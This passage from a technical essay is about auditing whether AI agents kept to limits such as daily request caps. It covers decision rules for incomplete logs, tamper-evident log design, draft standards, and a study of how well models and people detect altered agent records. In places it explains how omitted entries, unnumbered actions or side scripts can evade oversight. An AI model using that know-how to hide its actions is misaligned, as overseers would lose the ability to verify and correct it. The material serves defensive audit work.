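2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. "Our agent respects its request limit" is closer, but it leaves out the period, the counting rule and the records. An auditable version might be that the agent and its subagents sent at most 1,000 outside requests on Tuesday, from midnight to midnight UTC, under version 1 of the operator's counting rule. The records might be the harness's log and the log of a gateway, a component that every outside request must pass through, run by a team that has no part in running the agent.

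Zhao's decision rule has three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao wrote this rule for policies that apply to each action separately, such as a requirement for approval. It needs adjusting for a daily limit, which applies to the total. If the limit is 1,000 requests, it takes 1,001 distinct requests, rather than one bad one, to contradict the claim that the agent stayed within it. An operator with 870 entries can support the claim with slightly less than full coverage, by showing that the log missed no more than 130 requests.

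The parties should agree on the rule before they see the records, because an operator who already knows that the log holds 870 entries has a reason to argue that it is complete.

### Two days with the same log

Zhao uses a simple model to show what an auditor can conclude from a log. In the model, the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Other writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A "world" is one full history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

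On Tuesday, the agent could have sent 870 requests, all of which the harness logged, or 1,001 requests, of which the harness logged the same 870. An overseer who has only the harness's log would have the same evidence in either case, so any fixed rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent 1,001 requests, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it sent 870, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This result is Zhao's Lemma 1, and the comparison of the two cases is its full proof.

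Corollary 1 extends the argument to every log that the audited party writes alone. Suppose that, in any world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records that the rule uses. Then a sound rule can never return "supported". If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, suppose the agent also commits a violation that the audited party leaves out of its log. The claim is now false but the records are the same, so Lemma 1 applies. For a request limit, the added violation is however many extra requests bring the total to 1,001. The argument holds whether the log has three entries or 870. Signing the log doesn't help, because omitting requests doesn't change the signed entries.

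The corollary also applies to honest operators, since an auditor can't distinguish an honest operator's complete log from a dishonest operator's short one. The standard is strict because a far-fetched world in which the harness missed 5,000 requests can block a verdict just as easily as a likely one in which it missed five. An overseer willing to accept a probability instead of a proof can reach more verdicts by estimating the number of missing requests, but this requires extra assumptions. Evidence from outside the log can also rule out some worlds entirely. If the network lets the agent send only one request every 90 seconds, the agent can't send more than 960 in a day, whatever the harness recorded.

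Contradiction is easier to establish. Zhao's Proposition 1 concerns policies that require a grant, meaning a recorded permission, for each action. If the records show that an action in scope took place, and the log of grants is complete for the relevant period but holds no grant covering that action, then "contradicted" is correct in every world that fits the records. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party doesn't invent actions, and no grant can cover it, because a complete log would include that grant.

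The second half of that proof depends on the log being complete, since it infers from a missing entry that something didn't happen. Proving that an agent exceeded a limit of 1,000 requests requires only evidence that 1,001 requests happened, so the proof holds even if the log missed others.

### The email that only the gateway recorded

Zhao works through the verdicts in a made-up teaching case. An agent at a law firm or similar business summarises documents and emails them to people outside. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to the checkable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, the email must fall within a grant that names its recipient and attachment, and a signed-in person must approve that grant before the email goes out. The agent keeps its own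 log, the firm's authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

The agent's settings include an approval step, but they don't show what anyone approved in March, so the claim can't be decided from the settings alone. The three logs agree on one email. The server recorded its approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded its delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment. That email complied, but supporting the claim for the whole month would require a match for every other delivery.

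Another email went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no grant for it. A confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't a grant, so this single email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The storage migration, however, destroyed the server's log for one hour. An email sent in that hour also has no surviving grant, but one may have existed, so its verdict is undecidable.

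The gateway also lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log, which is signed and passes its cryptographic check, lists three. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, but that alone doesn't establish a violation. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account, in which case the email falls outside the claim. Zhao leaves the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway. If the identifier belonged to the agent and the grant log were complete, the email would be another violation.

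The same uncertainty affects counts, because a second record can reveal an action without showing who took it. The gateway's log proves that the account sent at least four such emails, but we can only say that the agent sent at least three until someone establishes who sent the fourth.

Zhao has not tested the method on real audits. The paper suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting parts of the records, and scoring how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when that is correct. The proofs show what a careful auditor can conclude, but until someone runs this test, nobody will know how often auditors would apply the rule correctly.

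### Which checks survive missing entries

Engineers who monitor machines over unreliable connections face a similar problem. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, give the example of a Mars rover whose low-priority messages may arrive days late. They call a verdict trustworthy if a monitor that reaches it from the damaged record would also have reached it from the full one. When events can go missing, a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is trustworthy only for rules where inserting events into the record can never change that verdict.

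An overseer can still rely on a conclusion from an incomplete log if no additional entries could overturn it. The table applies this test to common checks, assuming that every entry in the log is genuine and appears only once.

| Conclusion | Does it survive missing entries? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its limit | Yes | Extra entries can only raise the total further |
| The agent respected its limit | No | Extra entries could take the total over the limit, unless something caps their number |
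| A forbidden action occurred | Yes | One genuine entry is enough |
| No forbidden action occurred | No | The missing entries may include one |
| Approval came before the action | For one action, if both entries survive with reliable times; not for all actions | A lost approval looks like a violation, and a lost unapproved action looks like compliance |
| The error rate was a certain percentage | Only as a range | Errors may be more or less common among the missing entries |
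| The average cost was a certain amount | Only as a range, and only if the possible cost of a missing action has a ceiling | A few expensive missing actions can change the average greatly |
| Activity rose or fell | Only if the capture rate stayed the same or the change is too large for missing entries to explain | A change in logging looks like a change in activity |
| The agent behaved unusually | Yes for a single strange entry; no for a strange gap, total or sequence | Lost entries can make ordinary activity look strange and hide activity that was strange |

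Checks on the order of events are the most easily undermined by missing log entries, and they are also common. Kauffman and colleagues sorted the rules in an older survey of software specifications. Among rules that apply to a whole run, 37.2 percent forbid an event, require it, require it at every step, or cap how often it happens. For each of these, either a pass or a fail remains trustworthy when entries are missing. Another 56.8 percent require one event to come before another, and missing entries can make both passes and fails wrong. The survey covered conventional software, and the proportions may differ for limits on agents, but "get approval first" is one of the most natural rules to give an agent.

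A missing field can be as damaging as a missing entry. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable, however many entries there are, if none of the relevant entries contains a field the policy requires. If the harness records requests but not their destinations, the overseer can't tell outside requests from internal ones, so 870 entries no longer prove that the agent sent even one outside request.

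Kauffman and colleagues assume that the monitor doesn't know which events are missing, but information about the loss can support a conclusion that the count alone can't. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) builds monitors from an explicit model of how events go missing, and uses it to limit the effect of the loss on the verdict. For example, suppose the operator can show that the harness stopped logging only between 14:00 and 14:10, and that the agent's connection can carry at most ten requests a minute. At most 100 requests are missing, so if the log shows 870, the total is no higher than 970. This supports the claim that the agent stayed within 1,000.

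*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims more generally that, in its design, the surviving records still set sound bounds on an agent's behaviour when others are lost, and that an auditor can follow the links between records to find precisely which ones are missing. Its evidence is the design itself. For a request limit, the surviving records alone can establish only the minimum number of requests made. Links can reveal a missing record only if something that survives points to it, and an unmonitored script might make 500 requests without leaving anything that does.

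Even when a log is too incomplete to decide whether a policy was followed, it is usually enough to settle part of the question. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) present an algorithm that does this for disclosures of patients' information under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The algorithm treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a shorter policy to check when more evidence arrives. They prove that any fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the shorter one.

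The request limit allows the agent at most 1,000 requests. If the log has 870 genuine entries, the agent kept to the limit only if at most 130 requests are missing. Reporting that condition is much more useful to the next investigator than reporting "undecidable", because the investigator then knows how tightly any further evidence must bound the number of missing requests.

### Putting bounds on shares and averages

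A percentage from an incomplete log can be too high or too low, but the possible error is often limited. Let r be the number of logged requests, b the number of those that the receiving website blocked, and m the number of missing requests. The true share of blocked requests is between b/(r + m), if the website blocked none of the missing requests, and (b + m)/(r + m), if it blocked all of them.

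Suppose 12 of the 870 logged requests were blocked and the overseer knows, perhaps from a total on the network provider's bill, that another 130 are missing. The share of all requests that were blocked is then between 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent, if none of the missing requests were blocked, and 142/1,000, or 14.2 percent, if all of them were. The share in the log, 12/870 or about 1.4 percent, is near the bottom of this range.

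The range is 13 percentage points wide, the same as the share of requests that are missing. The two are always equal, because the upper bound minus the lower bound is m/(r + m). Studying the 870 logged requests more closely can't narrow the range, so the overseer has to recover some of the missing entries or make an assumption about them. If they went missing at random, 1.4 percent is a good estimate. If the harness writes an entry only after a request succeeds, most of the missing requests may have been blocked, and the true share could be close to 14 percent.

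A wide range can still settle a question. If the operator promised that websites would block fewer than 15 percent of the agent's requests, it kept the promise even in the worst case. A promise of fewer than 1 percent would be broken even in the best case. Only a promise between those figures, such as 5 percent, remains unsettled. If the number of missing requests is uncertain, the overseer should use the largest number the evidence allows. With 170 missing requests instead of 130, the range grows to between 1.2 and 17.5 percent.

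To put an upper bound on the average cost per request, we also need to know the most a missing request could cost. Suppose the 870 logged requests cost $43.50 in total, an average of 5 cents each, and no request can cost more than $1. The average over all 1,000 requests is then between 4.35 cents, if the 130 missing requests were free, and 17.35 cents, if they cost $1 each.

Mixing a complete record with an incomplete one causes a different error. If the provider's bill for all 1,000 requests is $50, the true average is 5 cents per request, but dividing the bill by the 870 logged requests gives about 5.7 cents. Poor logging then makes the agent look more expensive than it is, which could lead an operator to replace it with one that costs more but has a better log.

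### Comparing agents and days

Suppose agent A's log shows 870 requests and agent B's shows 900. On these numbers B did more. But tests suggest that A's harness captures 95 percent of its requests and B's captures 99.5 percent. Dividing each logged total by its capture rate gives

A: 870 / 0.95 ≈ 916
B: 900 / 0.995 ≈ 905

so A probably sent more requests than B.

This ranking is only probable because the estimates differ by only about 11 requests. If A's true capture rate were 96.2 percent instead of 95, the two estimates would be equal, and at 97 percent B's would be higher. An overseer would have to know A's rate to within about one percentage point to rank the agents with any confidence. Few operators measure capture rates that precisely, and a rate measured last month may not hold today. Often the most accurate conclusion is that the two agents were about equally active.

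Comparisons of one agent over time have the same weakness. If the logged total rises almost 9 percent, from 800 to 870, while a software update raises the capture rate from 85 to 93 percent, the estimated true total falls slightly, from 941 to 935. A constant capture rate would cancel out of the comparison, even if it were unknown. So before explaining a change in the agent's behaviour, it is worth checking whether anyone changed the harness, the model or the storage settings between the two dates.

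The missing entries may also be too few to matter. If other evidence shows that the agent sent no more than 900 requests last Tuesday, and today's log holds 950 genuine entries, the agent sent more requests today. This comparison requires an upper bound only for last Tuesday.

### Whether a silent record should count against the operator

In one of the closing discussion questions, Zhao asks which side the doubt should count against when the records don't show what happened, and whether a gap in the records can ever count as a breach.

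There is a good case for making the operator bear the uncertainty, since it chose the harness, decided how long to keep the entries and can repair the logging. A buyer or auditor can do none of these things. Leaving the uncertainty with the overseer also rewards bad records. If an agent sends 1,040 requests in a day, a complete log proves the breach, but a log missing 40 entries shows only 1,000 and makes the day undecidable. If the operator faces no penalty for an undecidable day, losing those 40 entries benefits it as much as obeying the limit would have. The operator can benefit this way without deleting anything, just by being slow to fix a logging fault.

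Treating a gap in the log as a breach would often produce false findings, because buffers fill up and storage fails even when the agent is well within its limit. In the email case, Zhao says that reporting a violation where the grant log is lost would be an error, because the grant may have existed. A strict rule could also encourage worse logging. If one operator's log marks where entries dropped out and another's loses them without a trace, an auditor can find the gaps only in the first. Penalising those gaps would encourage both operators to hide theirs. Some entries are also missing because the operator deleted them on schedule, as privacy rules may require.

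These arguments are compatible if the overseer reports two separate findings. Zhao treats a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the policy. The operator can then be at fault for the missing records even if no one knows whether the agent exceeded its limit. Similarly, a taxpayer who is missing a receipt may lose the deduction, but the tax authority doesn't have to conclude that the purchase never happened.

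An operator without adequate records shouldn't be able to advertise compliance with a request limit or collect a bonus for it. A fine for exceeding the limit should still require 1,001 requests. The penalty for poor records has to be large enough that an operator never gains by losing entries, and larger still if someone removed them deliberately. An overseer can still act on an undecidable verdict. If an agent might be overloading a hospital's website, it is sensible to pause the agent even though nobody has shown that it broke a rule.

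The parties can settle most of this in advance, since an auditable claim already includes the decision rule. For example, they might agree in the contract that a day with more than an hour of missing logs counts as unproven, and that three unproven days in a month breach the duty to keep records.

### How to word a finding

"The agent sent at least 870 requests" is accurate if the log entries are genuine, distinct and assigned to the right day. The more natural wording, "The agent sent 870 requests," is too strong because the log may have missed some. "We found no evidence of a breach" is also true, but it would be just as true if the log were empty, and many readers will take it to mean that there was no breach.

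When the record of approvals may be incomplete, a report can likewise say that the log contains no approval for an email, but not that nobody approved the email. Nian and colleagues note the same ambiguity for whole phases of an agent's work, where a log may not show whether a step never happened or just wasn't recorded.

A finding should also state when the overseer read the log, because late entries can change the verdict. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses three truth values to monitor systems whose messages arrive late or not at all. An overseer can treat a daily limit the same way. A log with 985 entries at midnight may have 1,003 by noon as delayed entries arrive, turning an undecidable day into a proven breach. Late entries can't make a proven breach undecidable again, but finding duplicate entries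 could.

For the 1,000-request limit, the whole finding fits in a short paragraph:

At noon on Wednesday, the harness's log held 870 distinct outside requests for Tuesday (UTC). The agent therefore sent at least 870. The log does not show whether the agent stayed within its limit of 1,000. Either a complete gateway log for Tuesday or proof that the harness missed no more than 130 requests would settle this.

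## Designing a log that shows its own gaps

On the invented Tuesday, the agent sent 1,040 requests, the harness recorded 935 and storage kept 870. If the harness had numbered its entries from 1 to 935, the overseer would see that 65 were missing. The overseer could then report at least 935 requests without recovering the lost entries. The agent would have stayed within its limit only if no more than 65 other requests went unnumbered. The 105 requests that the harness never recorded would leave no gap because they never received numbers.

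Sequence numbers are one of several inexpensive markers that a harness can add to its log. Each reveals some losses and misses others.

### An entry before the action and another after it

If a harness logs each action only once, before sending the request, it may record a request that never went out. If it logs the action afterwards, a crash may leave a sent request unrecorded. To avoid choosing between these risks, the harness can write two entries. It saves an opening entry, waits for the disk to confirm it, sends the request, and then saves a closing entry with the result.

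If the log holds both entries for a request, the agent sent it. A closing entry alone also proves that the agent sent the request, and shows that the log lost the opening entry. An opening entry alone is ambiguous, because the harness may have crashed before or after sending the request, or storage may have lost the closing entry. Suppose a log holds 860 pairs, 4 closing entries alone and 6 opening entries alone. The agent sent at least 864 of these requests and at most 870. A program that counted each entry as a request would report 1,730.

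Two draft standards differ on when to record an agent's action. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) pairs a signed record of the exact request the system authorized, made before the request is sent, with a closure record of the request the system logged as sent. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a design for keeping agents' records with an outside custodian, asks for exactly one record per action, made when the action completes. Under that design, a crash during a payment could leave no record of it.

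Saving an entry before each action delays the action slightly. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 tool calls for their tool Aegis, which checks each call against a set of rules before it runs and keeps signed records. At that rate, 1,040 requests a day would add less than nine seconds of delay in total. The strictest harness doesn't send the request if it can't write the opening entry to disk.

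A pair of entries can still only cover what passes through the harness, so it misses the requests that a script sends itself.

### Identifiers and sequence numbers

A unique identifier on each entry lets the overseer remove duplicates. In an earlier example, a log lost 10 entries and duplicated 40, so 870 entries stood for 840 requests. With identifiers, the overseer can discard the 40 copies and correctly report at least 830 requests.

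The identifier has to stay the same when the harness resends a log entry and change when the agent resends a request. If a retry keeps the first attempt's identifier, removing duplicates will delete real requests from the count. It is safer to give every attempt its own identifier and use a separate field to link retries to the first attempt.

Numbering records in sequence makes a missing record show up as a gap. Identifiers don't show this because they are usually random or based on the time. Emirdag requires each record's number to be exactly one higher than the last and treats any gap as a failed check. Each agent has its own sequence, so agents that work at the same time don't have to wait for each other.

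The numbering must continue after a restart, or the log will contain two requests numbered 1. If calls that the harness refused share a sequence with requests that went out, some of the 65 missing numbers may belong to refused calls, and "at least 935 requests" may be false. A crash between numbering a request and sending it has the same effect on a much smaller scale, because an agent that sends one request at a time can leave at most one number unused per crash.

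Sequence numbers also don't reveal losses at the end of a log. If the 65 lost entries were the last of the day, the surviving numbers would run from 1 to 870 without a gap. Nor do they reveal an action that the software dropped before numbering it, so an attacker who controls the recording software can hide an action by not numbering it. Emirdag claims that a gap gives evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls that software, but this holds only if the attacker removes records after they are numbered.

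### Starts, ends and silence

An end marker shows whether entries are missing from the end of a log. When a run finishes, the harness writes a final entry with the last sequence number it used. If that entry gives 935 and the surviving numbers stop at 870, the overseer knows that 65 entries are missing. A harness that crashes can't write an end marker, so when a start marker has no matching end marker, the overseer can't tell whether the last entries are missing. When the harness restarts, it can note in the log that the previous run ended abnormally.

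Each subagent numbers its log entries separately, so if storage loses a subagent's whole log, the other agents' numbers will still be unbroken. The main agent's log should therefore include the start of every subagent and, when the subagent finishes, its last number. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a delegation record names the agent that handed over the work, the agent that received it and the permissions that went with it. Every record also points to the event that led to it, so a pointer to a missing record reveals a loss. None of these records will reveal a subagent that a script starts by calling a model provider directly.

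Nian and colleagues suggest similar markers for phases within a run, such as waiting for approval, so that an auditor can tell whether a phase happened. They leave open how to measure this.

An hour without entries is ambiguous too, since the agent may have been idle or the logger may have stopped. The logger can distinguish the two by writing a short signal at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. The interval limits how many requests could be missing from the log. If the agent's connection can carry ten requests a minute and the signal comes every minute, one missing signal leaves a two-minute gap with at most 20 unlogged requests. With an hourly signal, the gap is two hours and up to 1,200 requests could be unlogged, more than the whole day's limit.

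The signal has to pass through the same code, buffer and storage as ordinary entries, because a separate timer could keep sending signals after the code that records requests had failed. Even then, the signal shows only that the logger was working. It can arrive on time while a script sends requests that the logger never receives.

### Running totals, refusals and retries

A sequence number is a running total of requests. For tokens and money, which vary from one action to the next, the harness can record the total so far in each entry. Suppose the total is 1.90 million tokens at entry 399 and 2.35 million at the next surviving entry, 450. If the action in entry 450 used 10,000 tokens, the actions in the 50 lost entries used the other 440,000. The overseer can't tell which of those actions used the most, but doesn't need to for a daily limit. The running total includes only usage that the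 harness measured, and the harness has to preserve it across restarts.

The harness should also log every reply it refuses, along with the refusal. This would have exposed the calls missing from SWE-agent's records, and it accounts for the tokens spent writing those calls. Aegis records allowed, blocked and pending calls as separate states, which also preserves the history an investigator needs.

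Each automatic retry also needs its own entry, but a harness can log only the retries it makes itself. If it starts a download program that tries four times and returns one file, its log does not show the other three attempts.

The invented fragment below combines these markers. The logger sends a signal every minute.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Request number | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
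| 14:00:00 | Signal | Latest: 411 | | |
| 14:00:20 | Opening | 412 | a7 | |
| 14:00:21 | Closing | 412 | a7 | Answered |
| 14:00:21 | Closing | 412 | a7 | Answered |
| 14:00:40 | Opening | 413 | b2 | |
| 14:06:00 | Signal | Latest: 431 | | |
| 14:06:15 | Opening | 432 | c9 | |
| 14:06:16 | Closing | 432 | c9 | Refused by website |

Request 412 has two closing entries with the same identifier, so it counts once. Five signals are missing, from 14:01 to 14:05, and so are all the entries for requests 414 to 431. The request numbers kept rising during the gap, so the harness was still numbering requests, and the fault must lie between the harness and storage. Request 413 was probably sent too and lost its closing entry in the same outage, though a crash could also explain the missing entry.

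If the 14:06 signal had given 413 as the latest number, the logger itself would probably have stopped, and the agent could have sent requests for more than five minutes without any of them being numbered. If all five signals had arrived on time with the number 413, the agent would probably have been idle.

### Which fields an entry needs

Markers help an overseer find missing entries, but the entries that survive also need the right contents. Nian and colleagues measure the two separately. Let S be the set of actions relevant to a policy, and F̂(s) the set of fields about action s that survive anywhere in the record. The Action Coverage Rate is

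ACR = |{s in S : F̂(s) is not empty}| / |S|,

the share of relevant actions that left any trace. Now let C be the set of actions that did leave a trace, and F(s) the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what action s did. Record Fidelity is

RF = (1/|C|) × Σ |F(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F(s)|,

where the sum runs over the actions in C. It is the average share of the needed fields that survive.

Suppose an agent makes five requests, and reconstructing each one requires four fields: time, destination, content and result. The log records four of them, two with all four fields, one with two fields and one with only the time. Then ACR is 4/5, or 80 percent, and RF is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 69 percent.

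The two figures need to appear together, because RF ignores actions that left no trace. If the log also lost the entry that has only a time, RF would rise to about 83 percent even though the log had got worse, while ACR would fall to 60 percent. By convention, both equal 1 when there were no relevant actions, so a perfect score may only mean that the agent did nothing relevant. As with the capture rate, an operator can't calculate ACR from the log alone, but can in a test with a known number of actions.

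Their Proposition 1 is the result, mentioned earlier, that a policy is undecidable if a required field is missing from every relevant entry. This follows from their definition, under which a policy is decidable only if the surviving fields in the relevant entries together include every required field.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it is useful mainly as a first check on a log's format. A log passes if even one of its 870 entries names a destination, but it is still useless for separating outside requests from internal ones. Failing the check matters only if the field is needed to tell whether the agent followed the policy. If the policy allows 1,000 outside requests and a complete log holds 600 requests of all kinds, the agent stayed within the limit even if the log records no destinations.

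The counting rule is the best guide to what each log entry should include. For a limit of 1,000 outside requests a day, each entry needs the UTC time the request was sent, its destination, the agent or subagent responsible, and whether the request left the machine. An entry for a script also needs a way to mark the number of requests as unknown.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A person who can edit the log can remove these gaps as well as the entries. After deleting 65 entries, they could renumber the others from 1 to 870 and change the end marker to match. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Emirdag calculates the chain value for each record as

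cᵢ = H(H(eᵢ), cᵢ₋₁, tᵢ, a),

where H is the hash function, eᵢ the record's content, cᵢ₋₁ the previous chain value, tᵢ the time and a the agent's identifier. Changing record 400 changes its fingerprint, so c₄₀₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later value.

However, anyone who can edit the log can also recalculate the chain. A digital signature on each record stops people who lack the signing key, but the operator has the key. The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest chain value that someone else holds. Suppose the buyer receives one at 18:00, when the log has 700 entries. The operator then can't change or remove any of those entries without contradicting the buyer's copy, but can still rewrite later entries until the next checkpoint. Each value takes up only 32 bytes, so hourly or more frequent checkpoints need very little storage.

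A signature added at the end of the month protects the log only from then on, as Nian and colleagues point out. It can't show whether anyone edited the log earlier.

Emirdag's design also sends each record to a custodian, who checks it and returns a signed receipt. The guarantees fail if the operator and the custodian are the same organisation or if they collude. The checks could also cause losses, because the custodian must reject any record that arrives more than five minutes after the software captured it. Entries held in a buffer for ten minutes during a network failure would therefore be inadmissible. For counting, it would be better to admit late records and label them as late.

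These measures protect only entries that exist, a limit Zhao states formally in Corollary 3. Where no independent record would show an extra violation, as in Corollary 1, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's own entries can never justify the verdict "supported". The operator can leave out an action without changing any of them, so every check still passes.

The same argument applies to sequence numbers, end markers and signals if the audited party writes them. They can raise the lower bound on resource use and help an honest operator find a fault, but they can't give an outside auditor an upper bound.

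In Dai and colleagues' test on aider, the harness's own hash chain passed verification for all 28 falsified records. A sequence number assigned at the moment of writing would presumably not have revealed the 14 omissions either, because the missing replies would never have received one. Having two language models judge whether each record was a faithful account of its run didn't help with the omissions. One model labeled 7 of the 14 records with omissions unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other labeled 8 of the 14 with omissions unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. Only a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications.

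Few operators have even a hash chain to rely on. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log that the framework itself writes, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model judged the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

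### How much detail to keep

Markers take up very little space. Stone's *AIVS* (2026) describes a signed record of about 200 bytes for frequent monitoring. If every entry were that size, a log with two entries for each of 1,040 daily requests and one signal every minute would have 3,520 entries a day. That is about 0.7 megabytes a day, or roughly 260 megabytes a year. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) also proposes constant-size records, for uses such as clinical trials.

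Keeping the full text takes far more storage. If the model reads 46,000 tokens for each request, as Qwen did per tool call in one set of simulations, and a token takes about four bytes, 1,040 requests a day produce about 190 megabytes, some 270 times the size of the log of markers. Most of this text is earlier conversation that the harness resends at every step, so an operator can save much of the space by storing only what is new.

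Privacy is usually a better reason than cost to leave text out of the log. Prompts and results may contain medical details, customers' addresses or trade secrets, and data-protection law generally requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest reconciling privacy with auditing through selective recording, redaction and hashes, but they don't show which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

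Kuehlewind and Birkholz would let a public record carry only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under tighter control. Emirdag similarly replaces a sensitive field with its hash, so that an authorized person who has the original can later check it against the hash. A plain hash protects long, unpredictable text well but protects short values, such as phone numbers, poorly. An ordinary computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers within hours and see which one matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this.

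Hashing the contents also doesn't hide how active an agent is. Emirdag warns that times and sequence numbers alone let an observer infer how often an agent acts and in what pattern. But an overseer enforcing a request limit needs to know the volume of activity. Removing the sequence numbers would defeat the purpose of the log, so the sensible response is to restrict who can read them.

For the count, a log entry only needs to show whether a request went outside, not which website it went to. But if the harness stores only "outside" or "internal", nobody can check that it classified the requests correctly. As a compromise, an operator could keep full addresses for a few weeks, have someone use them to check a sample of the labels, and then delete the addresses and keep the labels.

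### What the rules and draft standards require

No rule in force or draft close to adoption clearly requires a log built for counting. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording, but its general duty doesn't mention sequence numbers, end markers or outside checkpoints. An amending regulation of July 2026 set the current starting dates. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 is about as general and calls for operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. Among voluntary standards, Stone notes that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, requires event logging without defining a data structure, and that the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, deliberately prescribes no format.

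More detailed work is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes practices for identifying agents and controlling what they may do. It was an individual proposal in June, and by September an IETF working group had adopted a version of it under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS).

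AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to include at least seven fields. According to Munoz, the fields in the earlier proposal included the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool or resource, the action requested, the decision on whether to allow it, the time, and an identifier that links related records. These fields describe an action well but don't number it. Zhao points out that no such field can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

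| Document | What it asks of the log | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events in high-risk systems | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | An international standard for AI system logging | Final draft, not yet published when last checked |
| prEN 18229-1 | A European standard for AI logging | Under approval on 29 September |
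| AIMS | Seven minimum fields and tamper-evident records | Working-group draft |
| Emirdag | Sequence numbers, hash chain, signatures and an outside custodian | Individual draft; expires 15 October 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Linked records from users, agents and services, in a store separate from the agent | Individual draft; expires 19 November 2026 |
| Munoz | A signed record before sending and a closure record | Individual draft; expires 19 January 2027 |

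IETF drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and they create no legal duty, even where they use the word "must". Emirdag's draft comes closest to a log that shows its own gaps, but it covers only "material" actions, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. Downloading an ordinary web page might not qualify, so an agent could exceed its limit of 1,000 requests and still have a complete record under the draft, with no sequence numbers missing. For now, a buyer who wants every outside request numbered has to put that in the contract.

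## Comparing the log with a record the agent does not write

To check whether a log is complete, an outsider needs a second record of the same actions, written by something that neither the agent nor its harness controls. Sequence numbers, end markers and signatures can't prove to an outsider that the log is complete, because the operator's own software writes all of them. Reconciliation means matching the two records entry by entry, in both directions. Similarly, Zhao describes how financial auditors test whether a company's books are complete by starting from outside evidence, such as confirmations from third parties, and looking for the matching entries.

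Setting up a second record takes work, so an overseer might first try reading the existing log more carefully. Dai and colleagues measured how effective closer reading is.

### How often careful readers notice a change

The researchers had five harnesses work on fourteen software faults, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. They then made altered copies of 115 of the records by removing, changing or adding one entry in each. Three language models and a panel of 20 volunteers judged the altered and original copies separately, without knowing which was which. Three volunteers judged each copy, and their majority verdict counted as the panel's.

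| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Records with an entry removed called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| Volunteers | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini flagged most of the altered records, but only because it flagged records so readily, including two in five of the clean ones. DeepSeek flagged records with an entry removed about as often as clean ones, so its verdict was nearly useless for detecting omissions.

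Most records are probably clean in practice, so even Sonnet 5's low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 records were altered, then at the rates in the table Sonnet 5 would flag about 24 of them and miss the other 26. It would also flag about 50 of the 950 clean records, so about two-thirds of the flagged records would be clean.

The models could follow what they read, correctly naming the fault the agent was working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with at most 17 percent when they were given only the final code. But they were wrong about what their answers were based on. Gemini classified 96 percent of the passages it quoted as backed by something other than the agent's own words, but only 41 percent were.

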